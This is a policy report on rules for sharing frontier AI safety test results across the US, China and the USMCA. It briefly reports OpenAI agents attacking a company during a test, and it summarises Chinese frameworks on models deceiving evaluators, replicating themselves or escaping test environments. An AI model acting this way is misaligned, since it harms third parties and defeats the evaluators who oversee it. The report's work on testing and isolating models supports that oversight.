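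Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, from a company of another member as a condition of selling or using that company's software. Regulators and courts may still require access for a specific investigation or examination, if they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. California therefore could not make the Canadian developer Cohere hand over its code before selling a model there, but it can ask for a summary of test results, which is not source code. It is less certain whether a model's weights count as an algorithm expressed in source code. The article does not protect an American company from its own government, and it does not prevent any developer from sharing its code voluntarily.

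## China's rules and the US-China dialogue on testing

China requires many AI services to pass a government review before the public can use them, so its regulators can see some test results earlier than the EU's AI Office or California does. But the review mostly concerns content the government restricts, and Chinese developers publish few safety results. Several Chinese laws also limit what developers may send abroad. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI risks, and the US Treasury secretary later said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release.

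### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, it found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a named model, such as scores for harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. For 813 releases it found no safety disclosure, though the companies may have tested those models privately.

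SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, which makes its percentages hard to interpret. The nine companies averaged about 95 models each, so many were probably small, specialised or slightly updated. American companies don't always publish a separate report for such models either. The period also begins two years before the first White House commitments. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. American system cards often include such tests.

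Developers can also publish safety results long after releasing a model. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, which let anyone run it without the filters in DeepSeek's own service. The company published detailed safety results, including jailbreak tests, eight months later, with a September article in the journal *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate without the filters, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with them.

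Chinese companies have promised to do more. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release and be more open about their safety measures. The commitments carry no penalties. They are also weaker on publication than the White House commitments of 2023 because they do not call for a report on each model. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company was to publish a safety framework. By METR's count, 12 companies had published one by the end of 2025, none of them Chinese.

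The most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which describes tests of Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each danger, the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry.

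The results came too late to affect the release of these models, which were already on the market. But the report is good evidence that Chinese institutions can run dangerous-capability evaluations and publish summary results without breaking Chinese law. Developers that publish nothing therefore probably have reasons other than the law, such as commercial caution or a lack of pressure from customers and regulators.

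### What regulators receive before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that these duties depend mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. They therefore don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. It is less clear whether they cover a company that publishes a model's weights but runs no service.

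A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

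The company files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with information about its training data and how its staff labelled that data. Officials can also test the service themselves. They publish the names of approved services but not the test results.

This review gives the Chinese government information before launch, when it can still insist on changes, whereas developers in the EU and California can launch without approval. But Samm Sacks writes in Al Bayan's *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that the review's main purpose is to check whether models comply with Chinese censorship. A developer could apparently pass without running anything like the 200-question biology test from the earlier example.

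Chinese guidance covers more dangers than the binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the country's main cybersecurity standards committee, includes the risks that models might improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but Zhao stresses that it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right of access. Sacks describes a September 2026 report linked to the CAC that also calls for evaluations before deployment. If the CAC added these tests to its compulsory review, Chinese officials would receive dangerous-capability results before launch, which no Western law guarantees. The public and foreign governments would still see the results only if someone chose to share them.

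Legal liability could affect that choice. According to Sacks, the Supreme People's Court held in September that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. Academics with government links have proposed requiring providers to prove they were not at fault. Such a rule would encourage developers to test carefully and keep records, but could also make them reluctant to publish a result that a plaintiff might use.

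### Chinese law on sending test information abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer has an unreleased model that scored 62% on the biology test. Its testers have also found a jailbreak, and the model has found a flaw in another company's office software. No Chinese law specifically forbids telling foreigners about safety tests, but four sets of rules could restrict some of this information.

The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, so it covers all three items. It restricts exports of "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. A developer must pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Under rules issued in March 2024, however, a company needs to apply for this assessment only if an authority has told it, or publicly announced, that its data are important. A developer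 can therefore probably send an ordinary test score abroad. Authorities would be more likely to designate logs showing how a model could attack the power grid as important data.

Article 36 of the same law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban makes no exception for information that a company volunteers, and fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. It clearly covers a submission to California's attorney general and clearly does not cover an email to OpenAI. Whether it covers other recipients is unclear because the law does not define a law-enforcement body. UK AISI and CAISI have no power to punish developers, so they probably fall outside the ban, although CAISI belongs to a department that also enforces export controls. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose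 fines, so a Chinese developer might need Beijing's permission before sending it a compulsory model report.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects information that officials have classified through a legal procedure. A company's own test score could be a state secret if a government body commissioned the test or supplied classified questions, but a worrying score isn't secret for that reason alone. The counter-espionage law is less clear about what it covers. Since 2023 it has also protected unclassified documents and data "related to national security and interests", which a cautious company could read as covering test results on a model's ability to hack or to help with weapons.

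Rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, are more specific. The maker of a network product must report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Nobody may give unpublished details of a flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. The developer in the example could warn an American company about the flaw in that company's office software, but couldn't send the details to METR or UK AISI before they were published.

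In an early case in late 2021, Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, the severe flaw described earlier, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months because the division had not also told the government promptly. Telling the foundation was lawful, but the penalty gave other companies a reason to report to the ministry first.

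These rules were written for conventional hardware and software, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under them. A jailbreak that exposes a customer's files fits the term better than one that only produces a forbidden answer, as is also true under the US cybersecurity sharing statute. If officials treated both as vulnerabilities, a Chinese developer could still tell an American competitor about a jailbreak that worked on the competitor's model, but could not share it with a group like the Frontier Model Forum.

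China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology and technical data as well as goods, and it applies when a Chinese person or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner. A test score is not technology, but a detailed test method might be, because the 2020 revision of a separate catalogue of restricted technologies included some interactive AI technology and techniques for discovering software flaws.

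| Rule | The 62% score | The jailbreak | The software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, important data | Not unless officials designate it | Not unless officials designate it | Possibly, if it affects critical infrastructure |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Only if the recipient is a foreign court or law-enforcement body | Same | Same |
| State Secrets Law | Only if classified | Only if classified | Only if classified, which is likelier for government systems |
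| 2021 vulnerability rules | No | Unclear | Yes; before publication, only the maker may receive it abroad |
| Export controls | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, for the technique used to find it |

As in the United States, the summary score is the easiest item to share. The main difference is that a Chinese company has fewer published rules and court decisions to rely on if an official later objects. American export controls also restrict some sharing from the United States to China, especially with blacklisted companies such as Zhipu.

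### The September agreement

The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The United States then proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of certain AI incidents that affected national security. Both governments announced the results after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text.

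| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a communication channel | Same |

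The differences between the US and Chinese versions of the agreement matter little in practice. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the usual term. More importantly for developers, neither version mentions tests before release, information held by companies, or how the dialogue relates to national laws.

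The September talks apparently did not get far into details. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations said in CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) that time was very short, so each side mainly set out its attitude and concerns. The two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, suggested that they start by defining what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one country fails to report.

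Some of the difficulty is linguistic, because Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China's Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive evaluators or escape from tests, so CCTV News oversimplified when it contrasted an American concern about catastrophe with a Chinese concern about concrete harm from everyday use. But American and Chinese officials who promise to report "major" incidents could still have different events in mind.

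### Bessent's statement and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added testing to the public agenda on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the remark in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and The Straits Times quotes the same words in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent was describing American expectations, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed them. He spoke of sharing testing methods, not results for particular models.

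The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senior officials had so far mostly contacted one another directly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

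Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and met Xi for about an hour the next day. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Chinese account of the meeting includes a plan of action for the overall US-China relationship. At the summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

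An AI agreement in Shenzhen is known only from later American remarks. On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create "some joint safety mechanisms" (translated from the Polish in TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). He is not known to have said whether these would include testing.

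No official text from Shenzhen appears to mention voluntary sharing by companies, respect for national laws or compliance with international obligations. The expected exchange on testing therefore rests on Bessent's statement nine days before the meeting. A company wanting to take part would have no written assurance from either government that it could do so lawfully. In Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described what developers must do before release as the next subject worth discussing. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the November exchange or whether officials met separately. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

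### Methods and results

Rival countries can justify sharing test methods more easily than test results, because a method shows how to look for a danger while a result reveals what a particular model can do. Some methods would help both countries without giving either much of an advantage.

The clearest example is how to keep an AI agent inside its test environment. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company during a test in July. If agents from an American test entered a Chinese power network, or the reverse, officials might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would then reassure the other. Better isolation would make these accidents less likely, and a developer can describe how it restricts internet access without revealing how capable its model is.

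Shared testing methods also make later communication more useful. A warning that a model "escaped" could mean that it read one file outside its test folder or that it copied itself to a foreign server. If both governments used the same definitions and recorded the same test settings, the recipient could tell which had happened.

Sharing other methods carries more risk. Techniques that draw out a model's full ability should go only to trusted recipients, as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. A question set written by weapons specialists could reveal what a government knows and fears. An exchange could leave out both and still cover how to isolate agents, report uncertainty, or check whether a model has noticed that it is being tested.

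The safety argument for sharing results is strong when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, as Chinese companies often do. A warning before release could be the only chance for others to repair vulnerable systems or persuade the developer to wait. The argument is also strong for a closed model with exceptional hacking abilities, although its developer can still restrict access after launch.

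But a rival can also learn from a test result how far behind it is and what it could soon achieve. In Chow's report, former American officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade Americans to support the talks, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. Bessent has the same concern on the American side. He told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither government seems ready to share results on its best unreleased models.

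Private results would also be hard to trust. A government could understate a score to avoid alarm or exaggerate it to appear ahead, and the recipient couldn't check without access to the model. Sharing test methods avoids this problem because each country can try them on its own models. Developers could then publish summary results at release, which would let foreign testers repeat the tests on any model with open weights. Publishing would also avoid most of the difficulty with Article 36, which restricts handing data to foreign authorities, though developers would have to leave out classified or otherwise restricted results.

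Chinese and American companies might eventually exchange urgent warnings directly. The founders of AI Safety Connect, an organisation that works on international AI safety, told CCTV News that they were discussing an incident-reporting system with counterparts in both countries. Under this system, laboratories in the two countries would talk to each other while coordinating with their governments. But a Chinese laboratory could not send unpublished details of a software flaw to every laboratory in the system unless Beijing changed its vulnerability rules or made an exception.
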